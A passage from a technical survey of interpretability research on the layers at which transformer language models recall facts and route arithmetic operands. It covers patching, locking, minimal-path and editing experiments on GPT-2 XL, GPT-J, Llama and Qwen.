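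Their shares of the answer's logit were 18%, 24%, 27% and 30%, leaving out several components that lower it. On the Merkel prompt, subject heads might raise "German" and "Berlin" while relation heads and MLPs raise "French", "German" and "Spanish", so "German" ends up with the highest logit because both groups raise it.

This revises the third step more than it contradicts it. Geva and colleagues looked at the summed output of all heads in a layer, and a sum of subject and relation heads can rank "German" first even if no single head selects it. But Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, all for attributes linked to countries. So the account in which the last token queries the subject for a particular attribute probably describes a small part of what happens.

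The depths of these heads also overlap. Counting from 0, the three main relation heads are in layers 13, 14 and 18, the main subject heads in layers 17 and 21, and the main mixed heads in layers 22, 23 and 26. The first relation head is at a relative depth of 0.44 and the last mixed head at 0.84. There is no sharp boundary between narrowing the type of answer and picking the answer.

### What the order of the words changes

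In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes first, so the vector at the name can include information about it. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the relation comes after the name, and no position receives information from later ones, so enrichment at the name has to be general. Chughtai and colleagues put the subject first in all their prompts, which helps to explain why their subject heads promoted so many irrelevant attributes.

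In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) traced the effects in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, using 889 prompts of the form "Mozart's mother is". At the name, the logits of "Maria" (his mother) and "Leopold" (his father) hardly differed at any layer. At the relation word and the last token, the gap between them widened sharply around layers 19–20, counting from 0.

They conclude that enrichment and extraction each happen twice. In layers 7–20, MLPs and then attention gather general features of Mozart at his name. In layers 20–31, at the relation and last tokens, deeper MLPs and attention combine those features with "mother" to produce "Maria". So when the subject comes first, a second round of MLP processing occurs in the last third of the layers, where the three-step account includes only extraction.

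The evidence for the second round is mixed. Yu and colleagues scored neurons by how much each raised the answer's probability, then looked for earlier MLP neurons that feed the important attention neurons. When they used activation patching instead, the relation word mattered less.

Direct comparisons suggest that word order mostly doesn't change the layers where these steps happen. Geva and colleagues split their prompts by whether the subject or the relation came first, and subject information moved to the last token in the same range of layers in both groups. Blocking the relation hurt predictions more, and over more layers, when the relation came first, but they attribute this to the first-token effect.

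*Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Wang and Xu, 2025) tested Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on two templates, "The [relation] of [subject] is" and "Given [subject], the [relation] is". For both templates, noise-and-restoration experiments located information about the subject at the subject tokens in layers 0–14, about the relation at the relation tokens in layers 0–10, and about the answer at the last token in layers 15–31.

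In Llama 2 7B, the layers that Wang and Xu assign to the subject end six layers earlier than those that Yu and colleagues assign to the name, although both studies include prompts with the subject first. The difference in method moved this boundary by nearly a fifth of the model's layers, more than word order did in either comparison. Word order therefore changes which token can hold the combined information and how specific the subject's vector can be, but there is little evidence that it changes the depth at which extraction happens.

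Information about the relation also reaches the last token in earlier layers than information about the subject when the subject comes first in the prompt. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models (2024)* reports this for sentences such as "Given banana, the color of this fruit is", where the relation's effect at the last token appears in shallow layers and the subject's effect appears in deep ones.

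### Two computations in the same layer

Because of the delay between the relation and the subject, two tokens can be at quite different points of the computation in the same layer. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured this delay in Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Phi-2. The prompts covered facts, such as capitals, as well as past tenses, plurals and opposites.

Agarwal copied the vector at the last token from a source prompt into a target prompt, at every second layer. If the target asks for the capital of France and the source asks for the language of France, an output of "French" shows that the copied vector carried the relation. If the source instead asks for the capital of Japan, an output of "Tokyo" shows that the vector carried the specific answer. Agarwal defined the onset as the first of two consecutive tested layers where the copy succeeded in more than 40%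 of cases.

The relation's onset came at relative depths between about 0.2 and 0.45. The answer's onset came 10 to 16 layers later, at about 0.65 in the two Llama models, 0.75 in Phi-2 and 0.9 in Qwen2.5. The gap depends on the threshold, and in Llama 3.2 3B it fell from 12 layers to 4 when Agarwal raised the threshold to 50%. But the relation came first in all four models at every threshold from 20% to 50%.

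During the delay, information about the subject was already in the model, at the subject's own token. In early and middle layers, copying the vector at that token changed the answer in 90–100% of cases, while copying the vector at the last token changed it in about 2.4%. In late layers, copying at the subject's token changed the answer in 2–4% of cases, and copying at the last token changed it in 88–97%.

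In a middle layer, the vector at "Merkel" may already hold the facts that decide the answer, while the vector at "is" holds little more than the expectation that a language comes next. If relation heads and MLPs have begun to raise the logits of languages, the model is forming its next-token guess at "is" while it is still enriching the name. The same layer would then be doing "feature engineering" at "Merkel" and "prediction ensembling" at "is", so a single stage label would describe it at only one of the two positions.

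The overlap between enrichment and extraction extends into the upper half of the stack. In GPT-2 XL, the attributes rate at the subject is still rising at layer 40 (relative depth 0.83), well after extraction has begun at the last token. This late enrichment probably contributes little to the answer, because the effect of the vectors that Meng and colleagues restored from higher layers no longer depended on the MLPs above them, but an average over all positions would still include it.

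### Order, depth and component

The path of information from the name to the answer follows the order of the four-stage scheme. Attention joins the pieces of the name, MLPs add features to it, and then the answer gains probability at the last token. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer (2022)* gives some evidence for the first step. In GPT-J, attention at the subject's last token has a strong effect in the earliest layers, which the paper links to recognising the name, while MLPs, not attention, carry the recalled fact.

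Most of this order was inevitable, but relation information did not have to reach the last token before subject information. Because it does, the model can start promoting candidate answers before the subject information arrives. This is still consistent with the scheme's order, because the subject's features have already formed at the subject position.

The depths fit the four-stage scheme fairly well and the three-phase scheme less well. Enrichment in GPT-2 XL peaks between 0.29 and 0.48, inside the range for feature engineering, and Lad and colleagues (2024) listed a rise in patching importance as a sign of that stage. Extraction is harder to place because it both moves information between tokens and promotes the answer. Promoting the answer belongs to prediction ensembling, and extraction's centre at 0.69 lies within the predicted range of 0.5 to 0.9. But movement between tokens should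 happen near the midpoint, about 0.2 earlier than extraction does.

In the three-phase scheme, most movement of information between tokens stops at a relative depth of about 0.2 and resumes at 0.85. In GPT-2 XL and three of Agarwal's four models, however, the subject's information moves to the last token at 0.65 to 0.75. In the fourth model, Qwen2.5, it moves at 0.9, during the refinement phase. These results don't refute the scheme, which allows for middle-layer heads that are active only on specific prompts, but they show that the claim that "little passes between tokens" in the middle layers is wrong for prompts that ask for a fact.

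Factual recall nearly reverses the attention-then-MLP sequence in the 2024 version of the four-stage scheme. At the subject's last token, MLPs recovered 6.6 points and attention 1.6. At the end of the prompt in GPT-2 XL, attention produced the answer on more than twice as many prompts as MLPs did, in layers the scheme assigns to MLPs. Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern of early MLPs and late attention in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

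Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found an exception in Qwen-based models, where the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the MLPs (*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*). *Relation Also Knows* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 XL, MLPs are also active at the last token of the relation, from the early to the middle-late layers, so early MLP activity is not confined to the subject.

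The late MLPs do have the role that the scheme assigns to them. In Pythia 2.8B, they raised the logits of many countries when the prompt asked for a country, as an ensemble of prediction neurons should, but they did not favour the right one. On the Merkel prompt, that would make the MLPs partly responsible for the model naming a language, and attention to "Merkel" mainly responsible for that language being German.

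## Whether a fact has a fixed depth: alternative and non-contiguous paths

The depths given so far for enrichment are averages over many prompts, and most come from patching several layers at once. They don't show which layers a particular fact needs, or whether the model could load the same fact at other layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) tests both questions in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). The paper numbers layers from 0.

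### Locking the name, then skipping layers

The first step is to find the layer after which the model no longer needs to process the name. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", Hochman and colleagues take the vectors at "Angela Merkel" as they stand after some layer and copy them into every later layer, while the rest of the prompt runs as usual. They call this locking. Other tokens can still read from the name, but its own vectors stop changing. If the lock comes too early, the model continues with a word such as "The". The sufficient layer is the earliest one at which the right answer survives:

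$$\ell_{\text{attr}} = \min\{\ell : \text{locking the name after layer } \ell \text{ leaves the answer unchanged}\}$$

In their worked example this is layer 9. Freezing only the name isolates enrichment. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) had used a less specific version of the test that froze every token before the last one, and its model still performed well when the freeze applied from layer 16 onwards.

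The fact may not need all of layers 0 to 9. To find out which it does need, Hochman and colleagues run a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English", and save its vectors. The two names must have the same number of tokens. Then they search for a set of layers:

1. They feed Merkel's raw embedding straight into layer 5 and put Gates's vectors at the name's position in the layers they skipped. The model answers "English", so the jump was too long.
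2. They feed the embedding into layer 4 instead. The model answers "German", so layer 4 joins the set, and the name can do without layers 0–3.
3. They start again from the output of layer 4 and look for the longest jump that keeps "German". It leads to layer 8.
4. They stop when the set reaches layer 9, or sooner if locking the name after the last chosen layer already gives "German".

Gates's vectors make the test strict because any token that reads the name at a skipped layer receives information about the wrong person. A correct answer therefore means the model didn't need Merkel's vector there. Deleting layer 0 from the model is catastrophic, but skipping it in this way is much milder because the layer still runs at every other token.

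Hochman and colleagues call the resulting set a minimal path, meaning that removing any of its layers breaks the answer. A shorter path may still exist, since a search that always takes the longest jump can miss some combinations of layers. They ran the search on 2,000 prompts per model, all with one-token answers that the model gets right.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean sufficient layer (from 0) | 4.61 | 7.97 |
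| As a relative depth | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Mean number of layers in the path | 4.91 | 6.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean last layer of the alternative path (from 0) | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| As a relative depth | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Mean number of layers in the alternative path | 8.47 | 9.47 |

Nearly every fact needs more than one layer, so no single layer contains it. The claim that paths are non-contiguous is much better supported in Qwen than in Llama. Two thirds of the Llama paths include every layer up to their last one, and the average Llama path skips only 0.7 layers, compared with 2.0 in Qwen.

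These sufficient layers come earlier than the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL, at relative depths of 0.29 to 0.48. The two results come from different models and different measurements. Locking marks the point after which the model can give one particular answer without further processing of the name. That answer only has to remain the top token, even if its probability falls. Enrichment can continue long after locking without changing the answer.

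Individual facts vary far more than the averages do. In both models, some prompts have a sufficient layer of 15 or even 20, which in Llama means relative depths of 0.50 and 0.66. Two facts in the same model can therefore finish the same step at relative depths that differ by much more than 0.1, the margin allowed for a match with a stage scheme. The type of fact explains little of this variation. Broad questions, such as which continent a place is in, sometimes needed fewer layers than specific ones, such as where a company has its headquarters, but the ranking of relations differed between the two models. Prompts that put the name first had later sufficient layers in Llama but not in Qwen, though the sample was small.

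### Deeper routes to the same answer

To look for other paths, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the sufficient layer. For about four fifths of the prompts, they found a different path to the same answer, nearly always longer and deeper, with large gaps between its layers. They also joined the first part of a prompt's original path to the last part of its alternative. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. The layers of the two paths therefore don't always match one to one, and several layers in one path may together do what a single layer does in the other.

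The depth at which an alternative path ends depends partly on the search. The search takes the longest jump that works, so each step comes as late as possible, and the Gates vectors limit how late that can be. While Gates's vectors replace Merkel's, evidence for "English" builds up at the other tokens, and Hochman and colleagues suspect that the model must then compute "German" early enough to override it.

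They checked this by filling the skipped layers with the path's own most recent vector, which adds no false information. The path lengths hardly changed, but the alternative path ended later, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama and 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. These later endpoints are at relative depths of about 0.59 and 0.61. The search also used Llama's layers 27–30 in 9–15% of paths, up from 1–3%. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the amount of computation is a property of the task, while its depth is sensitive to the noise. Layer 14 in Llama therefore marks roughly how late the work can be done under one kind of disturbance, not a second storage site.

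The original paths kept their depth in this control only because the sufficient layer bounds them. Locking itself gives better evidence for that depth, because it involves no second prompt and so no counterfactual noise.

Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the model uses the deeper layers for enrichment in an ordinary run. The alternative paths could be remnants of training that do nothing unless an experiment forces the name through them. But they looked for only two paths per prompt and did not try every combination of layers, so there are probably more paths than they found.

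Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar redundancy in GPT-2 on the task of working out who receives a gift. They searched for one circuit, then for a second with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. Each circuit contained about 4% of the model's connections and got every example right when everything else was set to zero. Together the two circuits contain 2,351 distinct connections, of which they share only 96.

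They argue that this redundancy is part of normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. Their results cast some doubt on this. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing between two names. Yet the remaining model still contained all but 96 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either those 96 matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when the search has silenced most of its surroundings. In the second case, the circuit would show what the network can do, but not what it normally does.

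### Reading from an unfinished name

In the three-step account of recall, the last token extracts the answer from a subject vector that the MLPs have already enriched. Hochman and colleagues tested whether the vector at the sufficient layer is all that the rest of the model needs. They let the path run, then replaced the name's vectors with Gates's in every later layer. The right answer disappeared in 99.5% of cases in Llama and 99.4% in Qwen, so the model depends on reading the name after enrichment.

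They then did the reverse, keeping the finished Merkel vector in all the later layers and putting Gates's vectors in all the earlier ones. The answer stayed the same in only 55.5% of cases in Llama and 44% in Qwen. In the remaining cases, the answer also depended on information that other tokens received from the name at earlier layers.

In a further test to locate that need, Hochman and colleagues put Gates's vector at the input of each layer of a path but restored Merkel's vector at that layer's output. The name's representation then develops normally, and only tokens that read from it at that layer receive the wrong information. In 50.1% of the original paths in Llama and 63.8% in Qwen, at least one layer had to pass correct information to other tokens. For the alternative paths, the figures were 80.6% and 82.4%.

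About 15% of all paths needed correct information at layer 0, where the name is still a raw embedding. Hochman and colleagues did not expect this, since a raw embedding should not yet hold the requested fact. One possible explanation is that the name's identity passes to later tokens immediately and some of the recall happens there. That would fit the evidence of a second round of MLP processing at the relation and last tokens.

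For at least half of the facts, enrichment overlaps with the movement of information out of the name, even within the first few layers.

### Why a window of layers sharpens the peak

If recalling a fact needs five or seven layers working together, restoring one of them should have little effect. Zhang and Nanda found this pattern in GPT-2 XL. Patching the MLPs at the subject's last token one layer at a time gave only a weak peak, at layer 15 counting from 0 (a relative depth of 0.33). Restoring neighbouring layers together gave a higher peak than adding up their separate effects.

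They offer two reasons why restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one alone. Restoring them together blocks corrupted information from entering between them. The layers may also do something jointly that none can do alone. Suppose two MLPs each supply half of a feature, and a later head responds only to the complete feature. Restoring either MLP alone has no effect, so the individual effects sum to zero, but restoring both fully recovers the answer.

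In this example, the window shows more accurately how much the layers matter, and its peak shouldn't be dismissed as an artefact. But it would be a mistake to treat the centre of the window as the fact's location. The minimal paths suggest that some layers inside a window may contribute nothing to the fact. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and moving to windows only when the single-layer effects are small.

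### The layer that tracing finds and the layer that editing needs

The depth of a fact matters to researchers who want to edit it. ROME, an editing method developed by Meng and colleagues, rewrites the weights of one MLP layer, which they chose by averaging causal tracing results. For an individual fact, the layer found by tracing can change with the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris through GPT-2 XL with three wordings, and the peak fell at layer 12, 16 or 20, a spread of a sixth of the model. They tried only a handful of hand-picked prompts, and the peaks did tend to fall in the same region. At a finer scale, *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that for some facts, no fixed set of neurons is used for every phrasing of the question.

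*Does Localization Inform Editing?* compares tracing and editing fact by fact, for 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Many facts traced to layers outside the range 4–9 (counting from 1) that editing methods normally use, such as layers 16–20, but ROME could still change them. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

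Those percentages need some care because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance therefore probably comes from the gap between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to predict. The high success rate is more informative than the percentages, because it means that an edit works at almost any tested layer.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* explains that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Hochman and colleagues suggest instead that an edit succeeds when it changes one of the transformations the fact has to go through, wherever the fact is stored. The first explanation seems to fit better. If the second were right, edits well past the sufficient layer should usually fail, but in GPT-J they succeed at layer 25 of 28. The comparison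 is indirect, because Hochman and colleagues studied other models.

A case from Benz and colleagues also looks like overriding. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and "South" became the logit lens's top token at layer 42. After they edited layer 17 to change the answer to "Germany", that word was the top token from layer 24 onwards, so the new answer did not follow the old one's route through the model.

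Within each model, editing works best at a preferred depth. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, and compared the best single layer for all facts with the best layer for each fact. On one standard set of facts in GPT-2 XL, the single layer achieved 98.7% accuracy on the edited statement, against 100% when the layer was chosen for each fact. The gap was widest on a set of biographies, where the single layer achieved 82.6% and the layers chosen for each fact 89.0%, but a layer chosen by causal tracing reached only 68.9%. The best layers were much the same across datasets but fell in different parts of the three networks. A universal scheme would need the best relative depth to carry over from one model to the next.

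Tracing and editing can agree on average even if they disagree about individual facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the two layer by layer in models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Their results correlate closely across layers in LLaDA (0.98) but much less in Dream (0.33), where editing works over a far wider range of layers than tracing identifies.

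### Enrichment as a stage

The path experiments address some of the three questions asked about every circuit more than others. They do not show which component is involved, because locking and jumping act on a whole layer without separating its attention from its MLP.

The search only considers sets of layers in ascending order, so it could not have found enrichment running in a different order. A side result bears on the first step, joining the pieces of a name. Hochman and colleagues inserted the name's vector into an unrelated prompt to see whether the model could write out the full name from it. Along the original paths, this worked for only 12.9% of names in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. Recalling a fact about someone therefore does not seem to require a separate, earlier step in which the vector explicitly represents who the person is, although the test may miss identities in a form it cannot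 decode.

Whether enrichment has a fixed depth depends on what it means to call it a stage. The label holds up as a description of where models usually do this work. The average sufficient layers, at relative depths of 0.18 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen, lie in the first half of the stack, where the four-stage scheme puts feature engineering. They fit the three-phase scheme less neatly, because Llama's average falls within the mixing phase and Qwen's just after it.

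For about four fifths of the prompts tested, the fact does not have to be loaded at the depths labeled enrichment. These prompts have another path that ends on average near the middle of the model, or at a relative depth of about 0.6 once noise is removed, in the layers that the four-stage scheme assigns to prediction. Training seems to make enrichment happen usually, but not necessarily, at the labeled depths.

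## Arithmetic: where operands are moved to the last token

A model can retrieve a fact about Angela Merkel at her name because the fact depends only on her, but the answer to an arithmetic prompt depends on several numbers at different tokens. To answer "25 + 7 =", the model must bring information about both operands to one token before a layer can compute 32. It could do this at "7", where attention can read from "25", and then send the sum to the last token. Or attention could move each operand separately to the last token, which is called operand routing. Experiments on several models support operand routing and indicate that it happens somewhat before or around the middle layers.

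### Swapping the numbers in GPT-J

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced arithmetic through the 28 layers of GPT-J with activation patching. Their prompts asked for a sum, difference, product or quotient in one of six wordings, such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?", after two solved examples. They paired prompts that differed only in the numbers. Then they patched the output of each attention part and each MLP, one token at a time, from the prompt with result *r* into the prompt with result *r′*, and measured how far the prediction moved from *r′* towards *r*. The indirect effect of a component *z* is

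$$\text{IE}(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P_{\text{patched}}(r) - P_{\text{normal}}(r)}{P_{\text{normal}}(r)} + \frac{P_{\text{normal}}(r') - P_{\text{patched}}(r')}{P_{\text{patched}}(r')}\right]$$

Suppose a patch raises the probability of *r* from 1% to 3% and lowers that of *r′* from 60% to 40%. The two terms are 2 and 0.5, and the indirect effect is 1.25. Because the formula uses relative changes, a small gain in the probability of an unlikely answer can contribute more than a large loss in the probability of a likely one.

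The effects were concentrated in three places:

- the first layer's MLP, at the tokens of the two numbers
- attention at the last token in layers 11–18, with a peak at layer 13
- MLPs at the last token, mainly in layers 19 and 20

Stolfo and colleagues number layers from 1 in their formulas, so the attention site covers relative depths 0.39 to 0.64. The effect at the numbers' own tokens is unsurprising, because only those tokens differ between the prompts. The other two sites are harder to interpret. Swapping the numbers also changes the result, so a large effect at the last token could mean that a component carries either the operands or the answer.

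To separate these possibilities, they paired prompts with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that writes the result should barely affect the prediction, because the result is the same in both runs. Patching one that carries operands should still change the prediction, because it mixes numbers from two different sums.

The share of the MLP effect that comes from last-token MLPs in the upper half of the model is their summed log(IE + 1), where IE is the indirect effect, divided by the same sum over all MLPs. In GPT-J, this share was 40.2% when the result changed and 4.4% when it stayed the same. It fell from 43.2% to 5.8% in Pythia 2.8B and from 36.1% to 7.5% in LLaMA 7B. The attention profile in GPT-J kept its shape and still peaked at layer 13. Attention therefore seems to bring the operands to the last token, and later MLPs there turn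 them into the result.

The size of the fall needs some care, because the formula behaves differently in the control. When *r* and *r′* are the same number, it simplifies to

$$\text{IE}(z) = \frac{(P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{normal}})^2}{2\,P_{\text{patched}}\,P_{\text{normal}}}$$

The metric now squares small changes in probability, which shrinks modest effects relative to large ones, such as those of the first layer's MLP. This may explain part of the drop. But the strongest last-token MLPs also moved from layers 19–20 to layers 14–18, and a change of scale alone would not change which layers are strongest.

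Stolfo and colleagues patched the whole attention output of a layer, so they could not tell which heads were responsible. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, patched all 448 heads of GPT-J at the last token, on sums of numbers up to 99. Patching just 20 of these heads gave 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20 mainly carry the operands to the last token, and nine of those eleven are in layers 9–14, counting from 0. Four others, in layers 15–18, carry both the operands and the partly formed sum, so moving the operands overlaps with the start of the calculation.

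### Making the tokens wait

These experiments show that attention at the last token matters, but they don't rule out that the numbers also interact earlier, at other tokens. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *All for One* by removing as much communication between tokens as they could while keeping the answers right. They worked mainly on Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers that they number from 0, and on sums of three numbers such as "42 + 20 + 15 =".

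Their first technique, context-aware mean ablation, makes each token "wait" through the early layers without learning which other numbers are in the prompt. Take the token "20". They run the model on many prompts of the same form, with 20 in the same place and random numbers elsewhere. They average the vectors at "20" after the last waiting layer and put the average in place of the real vector:

$$\tilde{x}_t = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(x \mid x_t)}\left[h_t(x')\right]$$

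Here *x′* is a random prompt with the same token at position *t*, and *h* is its vector at that position after the waiting layers. The average preserves that this token is 20 and that it is the second number in a sum of three, but it contains no information about 42. If the model had started to add 42 and 20 at this token, the averaging would have erased the partial sum. At the last token, the average contains no information about any of the numbers.

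The second technique, attention-based peeking, limits which positions each token can attend to after the wait. It blocks attention as Geva and colleagues did for factual recall. For a few transfer layers, the last token can attend to every position, while each other token can attend only to itself and the BOS token at the start of the prompt. After those layers, the same restriction applies to the last token, which has to finish the calculation with the information it has already gathered.

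Mamidanna and colleagues score the reduced model by faithfulness: of the prompts the full model answers correctly, the share that the reduced model also gets right. Faithfulness stayed high when the tokens waited through layer 14 but collapsed when they waited through layer 15. Two transfer layers, 15 and 16, were then enough. With all three restrictions in place, faithfulness on A + B + C was 0.995. The last token therefore doesn't need a partial sum from the second number or to read from any number after layer 16.

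The early layers still do some processing during the wait. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways to keep the tokens apart, including feeding the raw embedding straight into layer 15 and letting each token attend only to itself and BOS, and all four had zero faithfulness. The averaged vectors seem to work because they keep the early layers' general preparation, such as registering that a token is a number in an addition, which the alternatives remove or distort.

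A reduced model can show that a route is sufficient, but not that the full model needs it. Blocking the last token's attention to all tokens except itself and BOS in the full model, one layer at a time, tests whether it does. Blocking layer 15 greatly reduced accuracy on every task, and blocking layer 16 reduced it on all but two. Layer 13 also mattered for A − B + C and A − B − C. But the reduced model, in which layer 13 is a waiting layer, had a faithfulness of 0.995 on A − B − C, so the full model uses some attention at layer 13 that it could apparently do without.

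The route is less complete for other operations. Faithfulness was 0.987 for subtracting two numbers, 0.887 for division, 0.854 for addition and 0.710 for multiplication. It was 0.312 for A − B + C, but the full model answered only 29.6% of those prompts correctly. For two-number addition, faithfulness rose to 1.000 when bare prompts such as "42+20=" were reworded as "The sum of 42 and 20 is". The calculation is the same, so the lower score seems to come from the form of the prompt.

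### The heads that fetch each number

Layers 15 and 16 of Llama 3 8B contain 64 attention heads. Mamidanna and colleagues removed them one at a time, always choosing the head whose loss did the least damage. On A + B + C, the reduced model was still 95.5% accurate after losing 59 of them, and the full model was 98.8% accurate after the same number of removals. Three of the remaining heads each attend from the last token to one number:

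| Head | Layer, counted from 0 | Number it reads |
|---|---|---|
| L16H21 | 16 | First |
| L15H13 | 15 | Second |
| L15H3 | 15 | Third |

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found two of these heads by patching the same model on problems with two numbers. In their circuit, too, L16H21 reads the first number and L15H13 the second. The circuit worked just as well when they blocked earlier attention into the position each head reads from. The vector that L15H13 copies from the second number therefore needs no information about the first, which agrees with the waiting experiment.

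Their circuit needs six heads for addition, subtraction or division, but 20 for multiplication, spread over layers 2 to 22. Two transfer layers would exclude many of those 20 heads, which probably explains why the reduced model did worst on multiplication among the two-number tasks.

One of the general heads, L2H2, reads the operator in the third layer (relative depth 0.09), far below the heads that fetch the numbers. This is compatible with a long wait for the numbers, because Mamidanna and colleagues kept the operators fixed when they averaged over prompts, so the averaged vector at the last token can already include the plus sign. Their method therefore can't show when the operator arrives. In Llama 3 8B, the operator may reach the last token before the numbers, much as information about the relation arrives before information about the subject in factual recall. It is less clear that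 other models do the same, since in GPT-J changing the operator had its effect at the same last-token attention site as changing the numbers.

### Earlier and longer transfer in other models

Mamidanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, using only two numbers because both models are very poor at adding three. Faithfulness fell gradually, without the sharp boundary seen in Llama, and the waiting period could last only about 11 layers before faithfulness became poor. They chose 9 waiting layers for both models, followed by 7 transfer layers in Pythia (layers 9–15, counting from 0) and 8 in GPT-J (layers 9–16).

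Even with these longer windows, faithfulness on addition was only 0.620 in Pythia and 0.647 in GPT-J. Across the four operations it ranged from 0.440 to 0.794. Mamidanna and colleagues infer that these models transfer information less efficiently than Llama. Alternatively, the models may have no single reliable method to isolate, since they answered fewer than 60% of the bare addition prompts correctly. The location of the transfer in GPT-J is better supported, because swapping whole attention outputs and patching single heads both placed it in similar layers.

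In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) found earlier transfer to the last token in the 44-layer GPT-NeoX-20B. They swapped the last token's attention output, one layer at a time, between prompts that differed in a single number or in the operator, such as "Please calculate 78 + 62 =" and "Please calculate 78 − 62 =". Layers 12 to 19, counting from 1, brought in information about the operands and operator. Swapping layer 14's attention output between prompts with different operators lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 30%.

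The logit lens suggested later timing in the same model. After attention, the plus sign became a consistently probable next token only at layer 37. The numbers became the top token at around layer 21 on average, and in 64% of cases only one of the two did. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model carries one operand explicitly and represents the other more implicitly, transforming it step by step into the result. But the lens may miss the other operand. It detected the operator 23 layers after the swapping experiment showed the operator having a large effect, so failing to find a number with the lens is weak evidence that the number hasn't arrived.

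### Word problems and Python

The short route through layers 15 and 16 handles several ways of asking for a sum in plain words. Llama's reduced model had a faithfulness of 1.000 on "What is the sum of 42 and 20? Answer:" and 0.995 on "If you add 42 to 20, you will get". It failed almost completely on two other kinds of prompt, which the full model answered correctly at least 99.4% of the time:

| Kind of prompt | Example | Faithfulness, addition | Faithfulness, subtraction |
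|---|---|---|---|
| Word problem | John has 42 cookies. Jane has 20 cookies. Together they have | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Python | a = 42; b = 20; print(a + b) # should print | 0.001 | 0.020 |

Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the model needs additional components to understand stories and code. But the averaging varies only the numbers, so the averaged vectors should still contain most of what the words contribute. It seems more likely that the numbers reach the last token by a different path. In the Python prompt, for example, the model might first copy 20 to the later "b" inside the brackets, and the last token might then read it from there. Waiting would erase that copy by replacing the vector at "b" with an average over many values. A larger transfer window might not help, since only the last token can read from the others during those layers.

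Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, provide indirect support for a difference in the path the operands take. They gave Llama 3 8B the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. In all three formats, linear probes could first read the answer reliably at the last token about halfway through the layers, and the same core of MLP neurons in later layers took part. If the answer forms at the same place and depth, the numbers probably reach the last token by about the same depth, even if they take different routes. This is an inference, because the tests of the shared neurons did not intervene on attention heads or on layers below the midpoint.

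### A sharp switch of control in Llama

If routing is as brief as the waiting experiment suggests, control over the answer should pass quickly from the number tokens to the last token. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, measured this in Llama 3 8B using prompts of the form "Calculate: 218+305 =", with numbers from 1 to 999. Yan took two prompts with different sums and, after a chosen layer, replaced part of one prompt's residual stream with the vectors from the other. The replacement counted as a success only if the model then gave exactly the other prompt's sum.

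| Layers, as numbered in Yan's tables | Success when overwriting only the last token | Success when overwriting all other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0% | About 99% |
| 17–32 | 100% | About 0% |

A second experiment set the output of attention to zero from a chosen layer to the end of the model. According to the tables, starting at layer 17 reduced accuracy to about zero, while starting one layer later left it at 99.9% or more.

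Yan's text and tables differ by one layer. In the text, removing attention from layer 17 onwards is harmless and the boundary is at layer 16, although the abstract puts it near layer 17. The main text numbers layers from 1 to 32, but the appendix runs up to 31, as it would if the count started at 0. Most likely, both versions describe the seventeenth layer, which is layer 17 counting from 1 and layer 16 counting from 0. This matches the result of Mamidanna and colleagues, whose last transfer layer is layer 16 counting from 0. Their paper also has a counting error, because it gives 14 waiting layers in one place, but layers 0 through 14 make 15.

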